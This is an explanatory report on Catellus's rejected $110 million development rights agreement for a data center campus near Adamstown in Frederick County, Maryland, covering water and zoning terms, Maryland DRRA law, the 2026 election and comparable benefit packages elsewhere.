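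The offer would have meant fewer or smaller buildings, but it looks as if the campus could easily have drawn as much electricity as before. Amazon plans to use 300 megawatts on the site where Rowan won approval for 777,151 square feet, or about 386 watts per square foot. At that density, the whole 2.4 gigawatts would fit into 6.2 million square feet.

### The nature reserve

The 433-acre reserve would have covered about a fifth of the 2,122-acre property, less than the 600 acres planned before the offer. The Daily Record's *Quantum Loophole breaks ground on 600-acre nature reserve in Frederick* (2024) reported that the company planned to plant a million trees and said the reserve would absorb enough carbon to help make the campus "carbon negative." University of Maryland professors and students had helped with a demonstration planting that March. Dave Tilley, an ecological engineer involved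 in the project, told the university he hoped the partnership would make the growth of data infrastructure greener.

Quantum Loophole's departure later that year ended the university's contract to design the reserve. By June 2026, the reserve had disappeared from the campus's public plans, according to Nature Forward, and Catellus had not explained why. The September offer brought back 433 of the 600 acres the first developer had promised, or 72 percent.

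Some of those 433 acres would probably never have held data centers. The county's 2021 preliminary plan for about half the property already included seven open space parcels and buffers along streams. Planning staff also wanted the developer to meet its forest conservation duties before it could apply for grading or building permits. The plan amendment that Frederick County adopted with the overlay designates 166 acres around Eastalco as natural resource land. If all of that land were inside the reserve, it would make up 38 percent of the 433 acres. The county did not publish a breakdown, so the amount of newly protected land is unknown.

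The public facilities amendment would have specified where Catellus could build, keeping data centers off the reserve for as long as the amendment applied. The county's summary does not mention a permanent easement, who would own or look after the land, or whether people could walk there. Quantum Loophole's version was to be open to the public, with trails and restored streams.

### The cut in drinking water

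Catellus promised to cut the campus's use of potable (drinking-quality) water by 80 percent. According to Conduit Street, the cut would begin only when a reclaimed water system was complete, a condition the county's summary omits. Neither source gives a completion date or a baseline in gallons.

The most useful public figure is the county's first-phase limit of 1.1 million gallons of cooling water a day for the campus. If the 80 percent cut applied to that amount, the campus would save 880,000 gallons of drinking water a day and still use 220,000. These numbers are only an illustration, because Catellus may have measured the cut against the larger needs of the finished campus.

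The example shows how much the promise depended on other companies. Rowan had already assigned 440,000 gallons a day to its first site, which Amazon will use. An 80 percent cut would have left half that amount for the entire first phase, so Catellus could not have met that target unless Amazon's site also switched to reclaimed water. The county did not say whether companies with approved plans would have to switch.

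Some of the buildings may need little water anyway. Aligned Data Centers says in its *Aligned Frederick Data Center FAQs* that its buildings circulate cooling water in a closed loop and release heat without evaporating water. If the baseline assumed evaporative cooling in every building, designs like Aligned's could have delivered part of the reduction without reclaimed water.

An earlier plan for the site also included cooling with wastewater. Technical.ly's *A clean cloud community is coming to Frederick* reported that Quantum Loophole planned a central cooling plant using "gray water" that flowed past the property.

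The infrastructure departed from the original plans. In October 2023 the county council allowed the campus to connect to public water and sewer systems, as Center Maryland's *County Council approves Quantum Loophole water, sewerage amendments* (2023) reported. GEI Consultants' *Environmental Management Plan #3 (EMP 3)* (2024), written for Quantum Maryland, covers construction of a separate line labeled "Potable Cooling Water." By then, at least some of the campus was preparing to cool its computers with drinking water. The 80 percent cut would have reversed much of that change, so it looks like a bigger improvement on the 2024 plans than on the original ones.

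### How reclaimed water cools a data center

Reclaimed water starts as sewage from homes and businesses. A treatment plant filters out solids, uses bacteria to break down organic matter, and disinfects what remains. Normally the plant releases this water into a river. For reuse, operators usually filter and disinfect it further, because leftover nutrients can feed bacteria in cooling equipment and leftover minerals can form deposits there.

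Pumps then send the water to the data centers through pipes that have to stay separate from the drinking water supply. The campus would also need storage tanks or a backup supply, since the data centers would still need water during a fault at the treatment plant.

In a typical water-cooled building, a sealed loop carries heat from the computers to a cooling tower. There, fans blow air past a separate stream of reclaimed water. Some of this water evaporates and takes heat with it, and the rest recirculates. Evaporating one gallon removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat.

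That figure helps explain why water use varies so much between data centers. Evaporating all 440,000 gallons a day at Rowan's first site would remove heat at an average rate of only about 46 megawatts. Amazon plans a load of 300 megawatts there, so it presumably expects to cool mostly with outside air and use water mainly in hot weather.

Evaporation leaves minerals behind, so the remaining water gets saltier as it circulates, and eventually the operator has to drain some and replace it. The Environmental Protection Agency describes a Microsoft data center in Quincy, Washington, that used drinking water for four to five cooling cycles before sending it to the sewer. In engineering, five cycles usually means that the minerals reach five times their original concentration, so four of every five gallons evaporate and the operator drains the fifth. Of 440,000 gallons a day, 352,000 would evaporate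 and 88,000 would become wastewater.

Reclaimed water generally contains more salt than drinking water, so operators may have to replace it sooner. If they could use it for only three cycles, they would discharge a third of the water, and the same amount of cooling would take 528,000 gallons. A data center that stops using drinking water can therefore use more water overall.

University of Illinois' *Data Center Expansion in Virginia* notes that data centers may return the water they do not evaporate as warmer effluent, depending on their design and the water's quality. Ordinary sewage treatment does not remove dissolved salt, so if the campus sent its wastewater back to the plant that supplied its water, salt could build up in the system unless someone removed or diluted it.

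Using reclaimed water protects the drinking supply much more than the river. A treatment plant would otherwise return most of that water to the Potomac basin, where people downstream could use it again, but water that evaporates from a cooling tower is lost to the local supply. The 80 percent cut would have saved drinking water and treatment capacity, but not reduced the campus's total water consumption by 80 percent. This matters most in summer, when data centers already account for a noticeable share of the region's evaporative losses.

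### Who would have paid for the water system

The Tom's Hardware headline listed a water reclamation system as part of the $110 million deal. The system was part of the deal because the promised cut in potable water use depended on it, but the $110 million did not include its cost. The seven payments alone add up to more than $110 million, and none of them is for water.

A reclaimed water system like this can be a large project. Stafford County, Virginia, is developing one to supply new data center campuses with up to 6 million gallons a day at peak, according to *Advancing a reclaimed water supply for data centers in Virginia* by Jacobs, the engineering firm advising the county. Frederick's system would also need treatment capacity, pumps and separate pipes, but its size and price are not public.

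Conduit Street describes the system as Catellus's own, which suggests that the company would have built it. But the county planned to supply the treated wastewater, and the county's summary does not specify who would pay for any extra treatment or for the pipes to the campus. If Catellus covered all of this, the offer would have cost it considerably more than $111 million, and any share the county paid would have reduced the net benefit to residents.

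## What would the developer have received in return?

In exchange for the $110 million package, Catellus asked Frederick County to keep the campus's zoning unchanged for at least eight years. That promise would have been valuable because a developer in Maryland can lose permission to build even when it owns the land and has the county's approvals.

### When a right to build becomes secure

A right to build "vests" when later rule changes can no longer take it away. In a 1993 case between Prince George's County and Sunrise Development, Maryland's highest court held that rights vest only when construction begins on a structure the general public can see. Judge Watts explained in *Lillian C. Blentlinger, LLC William L. Blentlinger, LLC v. Cleanwater Linganore, Inc* (2017) that a county can therefore change the permitted use of a property even after issuing a building permit, usually the last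 approval a project needs. One developer's lawyer told Frederick County officials in 2014 that Maryland zoning was "up for grabs" until rights vested.

Some states had dealt with this problem by setting an earlier vesting date in law. Maryland instead passed a law in 1995 that lets developers and local governments agree on the rules by contract, through a DRRA. Builders, land use lawyers and local governments had worked on the proposal together. It would give developers stable rules and counties more predictable growth and a chance to secure public facilities. Frederick County's own DRRA law took effect in November 2007, according to the county's *Development Rights and Responsibilities Agreement*.

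### How a DRRA works

Anyone with a legal or equitable interest in land can apply for a DRRA, including the owner and usually a company with a contract to buy. Frederick County's application form, *Development Rights and Responsibilities Agreement (DRRA)* (2026), requires signatures from everyone with such an interest, including lenders with a claim on the property. Quantum Maryland, the landowner, would therefore have had to sign the application even though Catellus submitted it, which may be why accounts differ on which company was making the deal.

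The agreement must state how long it lasts, what the developer may build and how densely, and the maximum height and size of the buildings. It is void unless it is recorded in the county's land records within 20 days of signing. Once recorded, it also binds later owners, so a data center company that bought a plot from the developer would have both the protections and the duties.

State law freezes the local rules on the property's "use, density, or intensity" as of the day of signing. Frederick County once read this broadly, and a 2014 agreement for a housing development also froze local rules on subdivision, stormwater and environmental protection. Frederick County Council's *Bill No. 19-05* (2019) now lets a DRRA freeze only zoning rules and requires the developer to obey changes to other local laws and pay fees at the current rate.

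A DRRA could therefore have protected Catellus from a wider setback requirement near homes, but not from a new stormwater rule. It also could not have stopped a county tax on data center equipment, if the state gave the county the power to impose one. Whether it covered new noise limits could have depended on whether the county put them in its zoning code.

A DRRA lasts five years under state law unless the parties choose another term. Frederick County limits the first term to eight years and allows one extension of up to five, for a possible total of 13 years. The 2019 bill proposed a five-year limit, but the council raised it to eight before passing the bill.

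The county can still apply a new zoning rule if it decides the rule is essential to public health, safety or welfare. Courts could presumably review that decision, but "welfare" is a broad word. In 2008 a state delegate proposed limiting the exception to an "imminent threat" (Maryland Department of Legislative Services, *Fiscal and Policy Note*, 2008). The legislature did not make that change, so counties kept the broader exception.

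The two sides can amend or end a DRRA by mutual consent. The county can also suspend or end one without the developer's consent, after a public hearing, if it finds this essential to health, safety or welfare. In Frederick County, the executive and the council must do this jointly.

### Whether a DRRA must include public benefits

Maryland's highest court answered this question in a case from Frederick County. Two companies owned by the Blentlinger family wanted to build homes on 279 acres of farmland near Lake Linganore. In November 2014, the county commissioners approved up to 675 homes and a 25-year DRRA. The parties recorded the agreement on 24 November, one week before an elected executive and council replaced the commissioners under a new county charter.

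A group called Cleanwater Linganore and several residents sued. They argued that the county had received no "consideration," the legal term for what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. They said the developer had promised only what local law or the rezoning already required.

A circuit court judge upheld the agreement, but the state's intermediate appeals court disagreed in February 2017. In *Cleanwater Linganore, Inc. et al. v. Frederick County, Maryland et al* (Berger, 2017), the court held that the DRRA was void because it brought the county no "enhanced public benefits," meaning benefits beyond what the developer already had to provide. The developer had offered a 24.5-acre site for a middle school but would have kept the land if the school board turned it down.

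The highest court reversed that ruling nine months later. Watts wrote that neither the 1995 law nor its history required enhanced public benefits, so a DRRA needed only the consideration that any contract needs. The court found sufficient consideration in the school site, the limit of 675 homes and the developer's agreement to wait until 2020 for most building permits. This made the requirement easy to meet, because the court counted the limit and the delay even though the commissioners had already imposed both when they rezoned the land. Courts also generally do not ask whether the exchange in a contract is fair.

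State law would therefore have allowed Frederick County to give Catellus a DRRA in return for very little, but county law requires more. The council's 2019 bill requires every DRRA to include benefits "above and beyond" the developer's existing obligations, and to state their estimated value and when the developer will provide them. Steve McKay, who later voted against the data center overlay, introduced the bill on behalf of Jan Gardner, then the county executive. The bill sets no minimum value, so the $110 million figure was negotiable.

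Under the bill, a developer that promises to build or improve a public facility must provide a financial guarantee, such as a bond, but can do so at any time before the agreement expires. Catellus could have had its zoning protection from the first day and waited years to provide a guarantee for public construction, unless the agreement set an earlier date.

The data center campus appears to have been eligible for a DRRA. Although the bill's summary describes the bill as limiting DRRAs to residential developments of at least 900 homes, the text applies its minimum only to developments with a "residential component." Nobody had tested this, because the county had not signed a DRRA since it adopted the charter.

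### What Catellus asked for

WCBM's summary of The Baltimore Sun's report lists the main protections in the draft. The county would have:

- kept its development rules for the campus the same for at least eight years and possibly 13
- protected the property from any rezoning, downzoning or removal of land that would prevent completion of the campus
- agreed not to hinder applications or approvals for the property
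- paid for its legal defense of those approvals while the agreement lasted

The first two protections would have reduced the biggest political risk to the campus. The courts had blocked the referendum by September 2026, but voters could still elect officials who wanted a smaller campus, and the general election was nine weeks away when Catellus applied. Louisa Conklin, the council candidate who wanted to reverse the overlay expansion, spoke that month at a rally outside one of the county's open houses on data centers, according to Willis.

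"Removal of land" probably means taking plots out of the overlay zone, since data centers are allowed only inside it. A new council could not have done this alone. Frederick County says the county executive has to propose a new map, which then goes to the Planning Commission and the council. Catellus would have been at serious risk only if voters chose both an executive and a council majority willing to shrink the zone, or if officials changed their minds under pressure.

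The county says that site plan approval gives a developer rights similar to those in the draft, and that Catellus already had such rights on part of the property. The draft's protections were worth more on the rest of the property. About 810 of the 2,122 acres lacked even preliminary subdivision approval, and some plots within the other 1,312 acres probably had no site plans. Catellus also wanted to move some development to different parts of the property, where its existing site plans might not have helped.

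The agreement would have given Catellus eight years of stable rules, so buyers of its plots would have known what they could build. The long period would have been useful for finding more buyers, since no data center had opened on the campus in the five years after Quantum Maryland bought the land. A plot with secure zoning should also sell for more than one that a future council might downzone.

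The promise not to hinder applications concerned a risk that had already affected developers. Fitzwater had paused data center applications in June 2025 and again in July 2026, and the second pause was still in force. A pause does not change the zoning, but it can stop a company from using it. The promise might have prevented the county from applying another pause to the campus, although the county could have argued that public health or safety required one. The promise would not have required planners to approve an application that broke the rules.

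The legal defense clause seems to have covered the county's legal costs, not Catellus's. Counties often defend their approvals in court anyway, so the money may not have been the main benefit to Catellus. The clause would have made it harder for a new administration to stop defending the campus. The county had done this in the Blentlinger case, when it defended the DRRA in the lower courts and then told the highest court that it was invalid.

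Catellus could have enforced all these promises through arbitration or in court. If a future council wanted to change course, the county might already have spent the money on the school or the park. The threat of having to refund it could then have discouraged officials from doing so, even if they had a good legal case.

### Who had to approve the agreement

After public comments closed on 10 September, Fitzwater alone had to decide whether to accept the application. If she had accepted it, Catellus would have owed a filing fee of $2,926 plus $25 an acre, or about $56,000 for the whole property.

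The Planning Commission and the council would then have reviewed the agreement, and the county would have had to give at least 14 days' notice of the council's hearing.

| Decision | Who makes it | Does the council vote? |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject the application | County executive | No |
| Check that the agreement fits the comprehensive plan | Planning Commission | No |
| Change the campus's approved floor area, water use and building locations | Planning Commission | No |
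| Enter into the agreement | County executive, with the council's authorization | Yes |
| Amend the agreement or extend it by up to five years | County and developer, after Planning Commission review | Yes |
| End the agreement without the developer's consent | County executive and council together | Yes |

The council had to approve both the first eight years and the extension, though WCBM's summary could give the impression that only the extension needed approval. A rejection did not need the council's approval, so Fitzwater could end the process on her own, as she did on 14 September.

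An unusual rule requires any negotiations over a DRRA between an applicant and an elected county official to take place in open session. The county attorney's office advised on how to comply, and Fitzwater chose to publish the first draft and invite comments before deciding whether to accept the application.

However, the county and the developer had already discussed community benefits earlier in the year. Fitzwater also told The Sun that the county had sought "absolutely as much investment as we could" from the developer. It is unclear how much of the package they had worked out before the public saw it. The open-session rule applies to elected officials, so it does not clearly cover talks between the developer and county staff.

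Residents would have had 30 days after signing to challenge the agreement through an administrative appeal. A referendum looks much less likely, because in 2004 Maryland's highest court described a DRRA as a contract rather than legislation, and Judge Bonifant had just ruled that the county charter allows referendums only on laws.

### Would the deal have bound future officials?

Some residents and elected officials told The Sun that the protections could limit the authority of future county leaders. The agreement would have done so by design, because a zoning promise would have been worth little to Catellus if the next council could cancel it. County officials serve four-year terms, so an agreement signed in late 2026 would have lasted through about two full terms.

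In the Blentlinger case, a new county government inherited a 25-year agreement that its predecessors had recorded a week before leaving office. It argued in court that the agreement was invalid, and lost. The court declined to consider the 2014 election because it was irrelevant to the legal question. The same thing could have happened in Frederick County in 2026 if Fitzwater and the outgoing council had moved quickly, since the council had backed the overlay map by 5 to 2 the previous December.

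The county correctly replied that the agreement would not stop a future council from shrinking the overlay zone, but the draft barred the county from making the Catellus property less eligible for data centers. If all 2,122 acres of that property lie within the 2,615-acre overlay, a council could have freely removed only the other 493 acres, or 19 percent of the zone.

The exception for health, safety and welfare might have been narrower than it seems. According to the county's summary, the draft limits the exception to reasons "applied county-wide," while the county code protects rules that are essential for residents of "all or part" of the county. The county confines data centers to the area around Adamstown, so a zoning rule meant to protect only Adamstown might satisfy the code but not the draft. A court would probably have followed the code, which a DRRA cannot override, but Catellus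 could have argued for the draft's narrower wording.

Critics had a weaker case on the full 13 years, because Catellus would have needed the consent of the council in office at the time to extend the agreement for the last five. Future officials would also have kept their power over taxes, fees and local laws outside the zoning code. Those powers would have been a poor substitute for zoning for a resident worried about how many data centers would be built, but more useful to a council that accepted the campus and wanted more money from it.

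### Was the development already approved?

Frederick Pulse reported that Fitzwater defended the offer by saying it would lessen the effects of data centers the county had already approved and bring the community "unprecedented investments." It is easy to accept that the investments would be unprecedented for Frederick County, which had never signed a DRRA under its current government and, according to Fitzwater, had never "done something of this magnitude."

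The first claim depends on what "approved" means. The campus would have been 3.3 million square feet smaller than the 17.4 million square feet of data centers that had passed the county's public facilities test.

But this kind of approval does not always secure the developer's right to build. Finding that roads and water are adequate does not stop a later council from changing the zoning. The county acknowledged that Catellus had protected rights on only part of the property and that the agreement would "extend them to the rest." Catellus would have had much less reason to offer $110 million for a promise not to rezone the campus if all of it had already been protected.

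Fitzwater's argument is therefore strongest for plots with site plans or visible construction, where the county had little power left to reduce the development. On the remaining land, the county still had the option to allow less building, and the agreement would have given it up. Whether that was a good trade depends on how likely future officials were to use the option. If they would have left the zoning alone, the county stood to gain money and a somewhat smaller campus while giving up little. But the agreement could have led to a larger campus than residents would otherwise have got if officials would have downzoned the undeveloped land.

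## Why was the offer rejected after two weeks, and what can still be built?

Catellus applied for the agreement on 1 September 2026, and Jessica Fitzwater announced it that day as a success for the county. "This is good, responsive government," she said in a statement quoted by Conduit Street. "This is accountability." In a notice carried by Frederick Pulse, the county announced the "establishment" of an agreement that "requires" Catellus to pay for community projects and make the campus more sustainable.

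Frederick County's web page for collecting comments was less consistent. The county opened the page by saying that Fitzwater had "announced an agreement," but explained further down that this was only a draft, which she had not accepted. Anyone who read only the opening could easily have thought the deal was done.

### Ten days of comments

Residents had until Thursday, 10 September to comment, a period that included the Labor Day weekend. The county said it chose these dates to give staff time to review the application and to let people comment while it held open houses on data centers. Officials treated the comment period as the open negotiation that county law requires, and told residents there could be further rounds.

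The open houses also gave opponents a place to gather. The rally where Louisa Conklin spoke was outside the Urbana open house, according to Willis. Other critics, including some elected officials, objected that the zoning protections would limit what future county leaders could do.

The county's page, now closed, doesn't show the comments or how many there were, so it is unclear whether residents mainly wanted more money, disliked the zoning protections or opposed any deal with Catellus.

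Fitzwater rejected the application on Monday, 14 September, two working days after comments closed. Staff could have read the comments as they arrived, but the county never published a second draft, so there was little sign of the negotiation the comment period was supposed to allow.

### The reasons for the rejection

Fitzwater announced her decision in a video. She turned the agreement down after hearing residents' concerns, Gibson reported. In a notice carried by Frederick Pulse, the county said that development should match residents' interests and that it wanted to evaluate the effects of data centers before approving more of them. Neither account identifies a term that Fitzwater found unacceptable.

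This makes it hard to know whether a better offer could have succeeded. If residents had mostly objected to the size of the payments, Catellus could have raised them. If they had objected to freezing the zoning, more money would not have helped, because the freeze was the main thing Catellus wanted in return.

County law set no deadline for accepting the application, so Fitzwater could have asked for more comments, sought changes to the draft or waited until after the November election. Rejecting the application outright suggests that she thought small changes would not satisfy the critics, or that she wanted to settle the matter quickly.

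The election is an obvious possible motive, since Fitzwater was on the ballot seven weeks later. On 27 August, five days before the announcement, *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) described "snowballing" local opposition to data centers across the country. Fitzwater had also seen the effects of that opposition at home in June, when Conklin beat Jenn Alcorn, the candidate Fitzwater supported, by 3,366 votes to 1,623 (Maryland State Archives, *Frederick County, Maryland*).

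But this is an inference from the timing, which also counts against it. Fitzwater announced the package nine weeks before the election, when she already knew the primary results, so she presumably expected voters to like it. If the election did influence her, it was probably because the public reaction was worse than she had expected. In that case, her concern for residents would be hard to separate from her concern for their votes.

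Catellus does not appear to have responded publicly to the rejection.

### The pause becomes a full year

On the day she rejected the agreement, Fitzwater signed an executive order extending the pause on data center applications from 31 December 2026 to 1 July 2027. The pause began on 1 July 2026, so it will last a year unless she changes it again.

The original pause was meant to give the county time to consider a state study of the industry's environmental, energy and economic effects, which MeriTalk identified as the Data Center Impact Analysis and Report. The study was due on 1 September, the day Catellus applied. The original pause would have given the county four months after that date, and the extension gives it ten. Neither the county's notice nor Gibson's report covers what the study found or whether the state finished it on time.

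The longer pause also covers the 2027 session of the Maryland General Assembly, which meets for 90 days from January. Legislators could change the rules or taxes for data centers before the county starts taking applications again.

The case for waiting is reasonable, but it is weaker in Frederick than in most counties. State Senator Katie Fry Hester told Spotlight PA (2026) that no standards yet exist for the local effects of data centers on water, air and noise, and that counties need time to update their zoning and other regulations. But Frederick had already spent three years on a workgroup report, an overlay bill and a map. Brad Young, the council president, made a similar argument against the pause in July.

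Catellus's draft would have barred the county from hindering applications for the campus, so it would have been awkward for Fitzwater to accept the draft while extending a pause that could hinder them.

### Which buildings can go ahead

The pause stops applications, but construction that the county has already approved can continue. To build on the campus, a company normally needs a subdivision plan, which divides the land into plots and roads, then a site plan for the buildings on each plot, and finally building permits. The Maryland Department of Planning says the county had approved many site plans in the part of the campus with preliminary subdivision approval, and that companies were already building under them in 2025.

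The clearest examples are Amazon's four buildings on Digital Drive and the two that Aligned has started on its own plot. Aligned plans two more there, and Rowan plans seven on its other two sites, which makes 15 known buildings. It is unclear whether the county has approved site plans for all of them, or how much floor area the approved plans cover in total. Rowan's first site, which Amazon will use, has 777,151 square feet, 4.5 percent of the 17.4 million that the county's public facilities approval allows.

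Whether the remaining plots can be built on depends on how the county defines an approved project. WFMD reported that when Fitzwater paused applications in 2025, she exempted any data center that already had a "letter of understanding" under the county's public facilities law. The campus had passed the public facilities test by then, so the exemption probably covered it. MeriTalk's summary of the July 2026 order does not mention a similar exemption.

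If the 2026 order has the same exemption, Catellus and its buyers can keep submitting site plans for the rest of the 17.4 million square feet, and the pause mainly affects the farmland that the council rezoned. If the order exempts only projects with approved site plans, the undeveloped plots on the campus must also wait until July 2027. Catellus asked for a promise that the county would not hinder its applications, which suggests the company thought the pause could affect it.

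| Land | Position after 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Plots with approved site plans, including Amazon's | Construction can continue |
| Other plots on the old Eastalco property | Still need site plans and, in some places, subdivision approval; the pause may block both |
| Farmland that the council rezoned, such as Windridge | Keeps its industrial zoning, but new applications must wait until July 2027 |
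| 384 acres of farmland in the overlay that the council did not rezone | Needs a council vote on zoning as well as an end to the pause |
| Industrial land outside the overlay | New data centers not allowed, with or without the pause |

The pause also covers substations, which could delay even approved buildings. A company with a site plan but no approved substation might finish a data center and be unable to open it because it has no grid connection. This again depends on whether the 2026 order has an exemption like the one in 2025, which covered both substations and data centers.

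Fitzwater's second July order, which requires developers to register their expected energy use with the state, could also slow new projects. The order probably refers to a new state registry of data centers' energy and water use, which takes effect in January 2027. If so, developers could not have met the requirement in 2026 even without the pause.

### What happened to the limits Catellus offered

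Catellus had offered to accept limits on floor area, drinking water and land through the agreement and an accompanying amendment to its public facilities approval. None of these limits took effect. Some weaker protections remain because they come from earlier approvals or from county and state rules.

The proposed cut in floor area lapsed with the offer. Catellus can still build up to 17.4 million square feet of data centers under its existing approval, which runs until December 2035. That is about 23 percent more than the 14.1 million square feet it would have accepted, so on paper the rejection left residents facing a larger campus. But Catellus also did not get the zoning protection it wanted, and a future council may be able to reduce what it builds on plots where its rights are not yet secure.

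Catellus also has no obligation to cut **drinking water** use by 80 percent. The county's limit of 1.1 million gallons of cooling water a day still applies to the first phase of the campus. The county had planned to supply treated wastewater before Catellus made its offer, so some data centers may use it anyway, but no agreement sets a target for how much drinking water it must replace. The state registry will make water use easier to track but won't limit it.

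The offer of a 433-acre **nature reserve** lapsed too. The county's land use plan still designates 166 acres around Eastalco as natural resource land, and the developer must still follow forest conservation rules and keep the open space and stream buffers in its 2021 plan. Even if the proposed reserve included all 166 acres, the other 267 would be protected only where the forest rules or the 2021 plan cover them.

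Catellus could still ask to amend its public facilities approval without a new benefits agreement, because the county handles such amendments separately. The pause may prevent staff from processing the request, however. Catellus has a reason to ask because it wanted to move some development elsewhere on the property. The Planning Commission could then press for some of the same limits, but Catellus would have much less reason to offer them without eight years of stable zoning in return.

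The seven payments also lapsed, including the $10.5 million for farmland, so the county still has no agreement to fund the five-for-one preservation that the council intended when it rezoned the 832 acres. The rejection did not cancel Rowan's separate pledge to Carroll Manor Elementary.

The county also lost Catellus's promised support for a state law that would let the county tax data center equipment, though it can still seek that power. In September 2025 the council heard testimony on asking the General Assembly for it. WFMD reported that Kelly Schulz of the Maryland Tech Council opposed the idea because it could discourage companies from coming to Frederick. Catellus's backing might have helped answer that objection by showing that at least one developer could accept the tax.

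### The governor changes course

On 23 September, nine days after the rejection, Governor Wes Moore signed an executive order on data centers. *Maryland governor signs executive order establishing new framework for data center development* (Ramirez, 2026) reported that the order sets strict requirements for transparency and accountability. Moore also announced that he would work with the General Assembly to repeal the state's 2020 sales and use tax exemption for data centers.

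The plan to repeal the exemption was a clear change for Moore, who in 2024 had signed the law that made it easier for data centers to install backup generators. The Banner described him as welcoming data centers while he tried to attract industries such as quantum computing and aerospace to a state hurt by federal funding cuts. Even then, he wanted developers to involve local communities, and he had set up a data center task force and a public dashboard to track projects.

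A state council on permitting featured the Frederick campus as a pilot project in September 2025, when Dave Irvin of Catellus gave a presentation, according to the Maryland Department of Planning's *MCPRC Minutes* (2025).

The governor's order is unlikely to stop the buildings under construction near Adamstown. An executive order directs state agencies, while counties control land use and noise. Hester says counties can set tougher limits than the state.

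Repealing the tax exemption could matter more to the companies there, because they buy large amounts of equipment and replace it regularly. Only the General Assembly can repeal it, and its next regular session starts in January 2027. The effect on Frederick will depend on whether legislators let companies that already have the exemption keep it. Moore won another term in November, so he will be in office to pursue the plan.

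### The November election

Fitzwater, a Democrat, beat the Republican Jeff Holtzinger in the election on 3 November. Democrats won six of the seven council seats, and Mason Carter kept the other for the Republicans. Gibson (2026) listed the winners the next morning in *Frederick County Voters Decide Local Leadership as Maryland Election Results Take Shape*, before officials had counted all the mail-in and provisional ballots. The count was still unofficial on 10 November, three days before local boards expected to certify it (Maryland State Board of Elections, *Unofficial 2026 Gubernatorial General Election Results*, 2026). The winners below are from election night, and later ballots could have changed a close race.

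| Seat | Winner | Previous member | Winner's position on the campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countywide | Tiffany Grant | Brad Young | Opposed rezoning farmland |
| Countywide | Renee Knapp | Renee Knapp | Voted for the overlay bill |
| District 1, including Adamstown | Louisa Conklin | Jerry Donald | Wants to reverse the overlay expansion |
| District 2 | Jamie Shopland | Steve McKay | Unclear |
| District 3 | Christian Benford | M.C. Keegan-Ayer | Unclear |
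| District 4 | Kavonté Duckett | Kavonté Duckett | Voted for the overlay bill |
| District 5 | Mason Carter | Mason Carter | Voted for the overlay bill |

The new council looks less favorable to the campus than the old one, but no clear majority opposes it. Five members of the old council voted for the overlay bill, and three of them remain. Grant replaced a supporter, while Conklin replaced Donald, who had voted against the bill. If Grant and Conklin want to shrink the overlay, they will need both Shopland and Benford, or one of the three members who voted to create it.

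A vote for the overlay bill is also an imperfect guide to a council member's current views. The bill kept data centers out of the rest of the county, so a member could have supported it without wanting a larger campus. The council never voted on Catellus's agreement, because Fitzwater rejected it first.

Even with four votes, opponents could not redraw the overlay map unless Fitzwater proposed a new one. Her 2025 draft would have kept the farmland zoned for agriculture, so she might be more willing to revisit that land than the old smelter site, where construction is under way.

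The election results reflected more than opinion about data centers. Ruberg and Fenton (2026), in *In increasingly blue Frederick County, voters echo national anger, calls for change*, reported that Democrats gained seats in Frederick as part of a national wave and that many residents said national issues had influenced their votes. Conklin's victory is the best evidence of local feeling about the campus, because she made the overlay central to her campaign.

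It is also unclear whether rejecting the agreement helped Fitzwater win. In June, she received 20,409 votes in an unopposed Democratic primary, while the two Republican candidates received 16,002 between them. Primary turnout is only a rough guide, but it suggests she already had an advantage before Catellus made its offer.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a revised offer from Catellus, a lawsuit over the rejection or a council bill to shrink the overlay. Catellus could probably apply again before the pause ends. It submitted its September application during the pause, and the county's description of the process includes no waiting period after a rejection. Fitzwater would again decide whether to accept the application, but the new council would have to authorize any agreement before she could sign it.

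## How large was the package beside other deals and the campus's own taxes?

If Catellus applies again, the county will have to decide whether $110 million is enough. A county in Indiana had probably already approved a package about three times as large when news reports called the September offer the largest of its kind in the country. The offer was also small next to the taxes that Catellus expected the campus to pay, although estimates of those taxes differ by a factor of five.

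### Where the "largest ever" claim came from

The claim reached a wide audience through Tom's Hardware, which credited a report by The Information, a technology news site. Tom's Hardware called the package the "biggest-ever" in the United States in its headline, but more cautiously described it in the article as "purported to be the biggest residential benefits package yet to be offered."

That wording covers offers as well as signed deals, so the county's rejection doesn't affect the claim. "Residential benefits" suggests that taxes don't count. However, the article also listed water reclamation, which the $110 million did not cover. It is unclear what The Information counted or which other packages it compared with Frederick's.

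Any ranking of the $110 million offer against other deals is uncertain because many deals are secret. *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports that signed agreements were hard to find because officials and developers often negotiate under nondisclosure agreements.

The record of such deals is also short. Lancaster, Pennsylvania, was due to vote on its agreement on 20 November 2025, according to WHP 580's *Lancaster Council Votes on Data Center Agreement* (2025). World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* describes Lancaster's as the first public benefits agreement for a data center that the institute knows of. If that is right, "biggest ever" compared the offer with about ten months of public agreements, plus any known donations and private deals.

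### Larger packages in Indiana

The best evidence against the claim comes from Birmingham (2026), in *The hidden cost of AI*, an opinion article that Fortune published seven weeks before the Frederick report. She wrote that Jasper County, Indiana, had approved a plan that would bring in $98 million upfront and $23 million a year for ten years, or $328 million in all. She also wrote that Hobart, an Indiana city of about 30,000 people, had obtained roughly $200 million in commitments from Amazon, eight times what its tax levy raises in a year.

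Birmingham is an executive at NiSource, a utility company that has signed power agreements with Amazon, and her article favors such deals. She doesn't break down either total, so the figures need checking against local records. But Jasper County's total would have to be overstated threefold for Frederick's offer to match it.

The other packages with published amounts are much smaller. *Want an animal shelter?* (Hoplamazian, 2026) describes several, including a $15 million animal shelter in Texas and a recreation center with a lazy river in Michigan. The Michigan money came from companies behind a site in Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. The village of DeForest, Wisconsin, lost its package when the project collapsed (Wisconsin Watch, 2026).

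| Place | Company | Amount | Period of payment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jasper County, Indiana | Unclear | $328 million | $98 million upfront, the rest over ten years | Approved |
| Hobart, Indiana | Amazon | About $200 million | Unclear | Agreed |
| Frederick County, Maryland | Catellus | $110 million | Unclear; agreement of 8 to 13 years | Offered, then refused |
| DeForest, Wisconsin | QTS | Tens of millions, plus taxes | Unclear | Negotiated, then dropped |
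| Lancaster, Pennsylvania | Chirisa | $20 million | Unclear; agreement of 20 years | Signed |
| St. Louis, Missouri | Unclear | About $15 million | Unclear | Main terms agreed |
| Ellis County, Texas | Compass | $15 million | Unclear | Paid |
| Saline, Michigan | OpenAI, Oracle and others | $10 million | Unclear | Donation announced |
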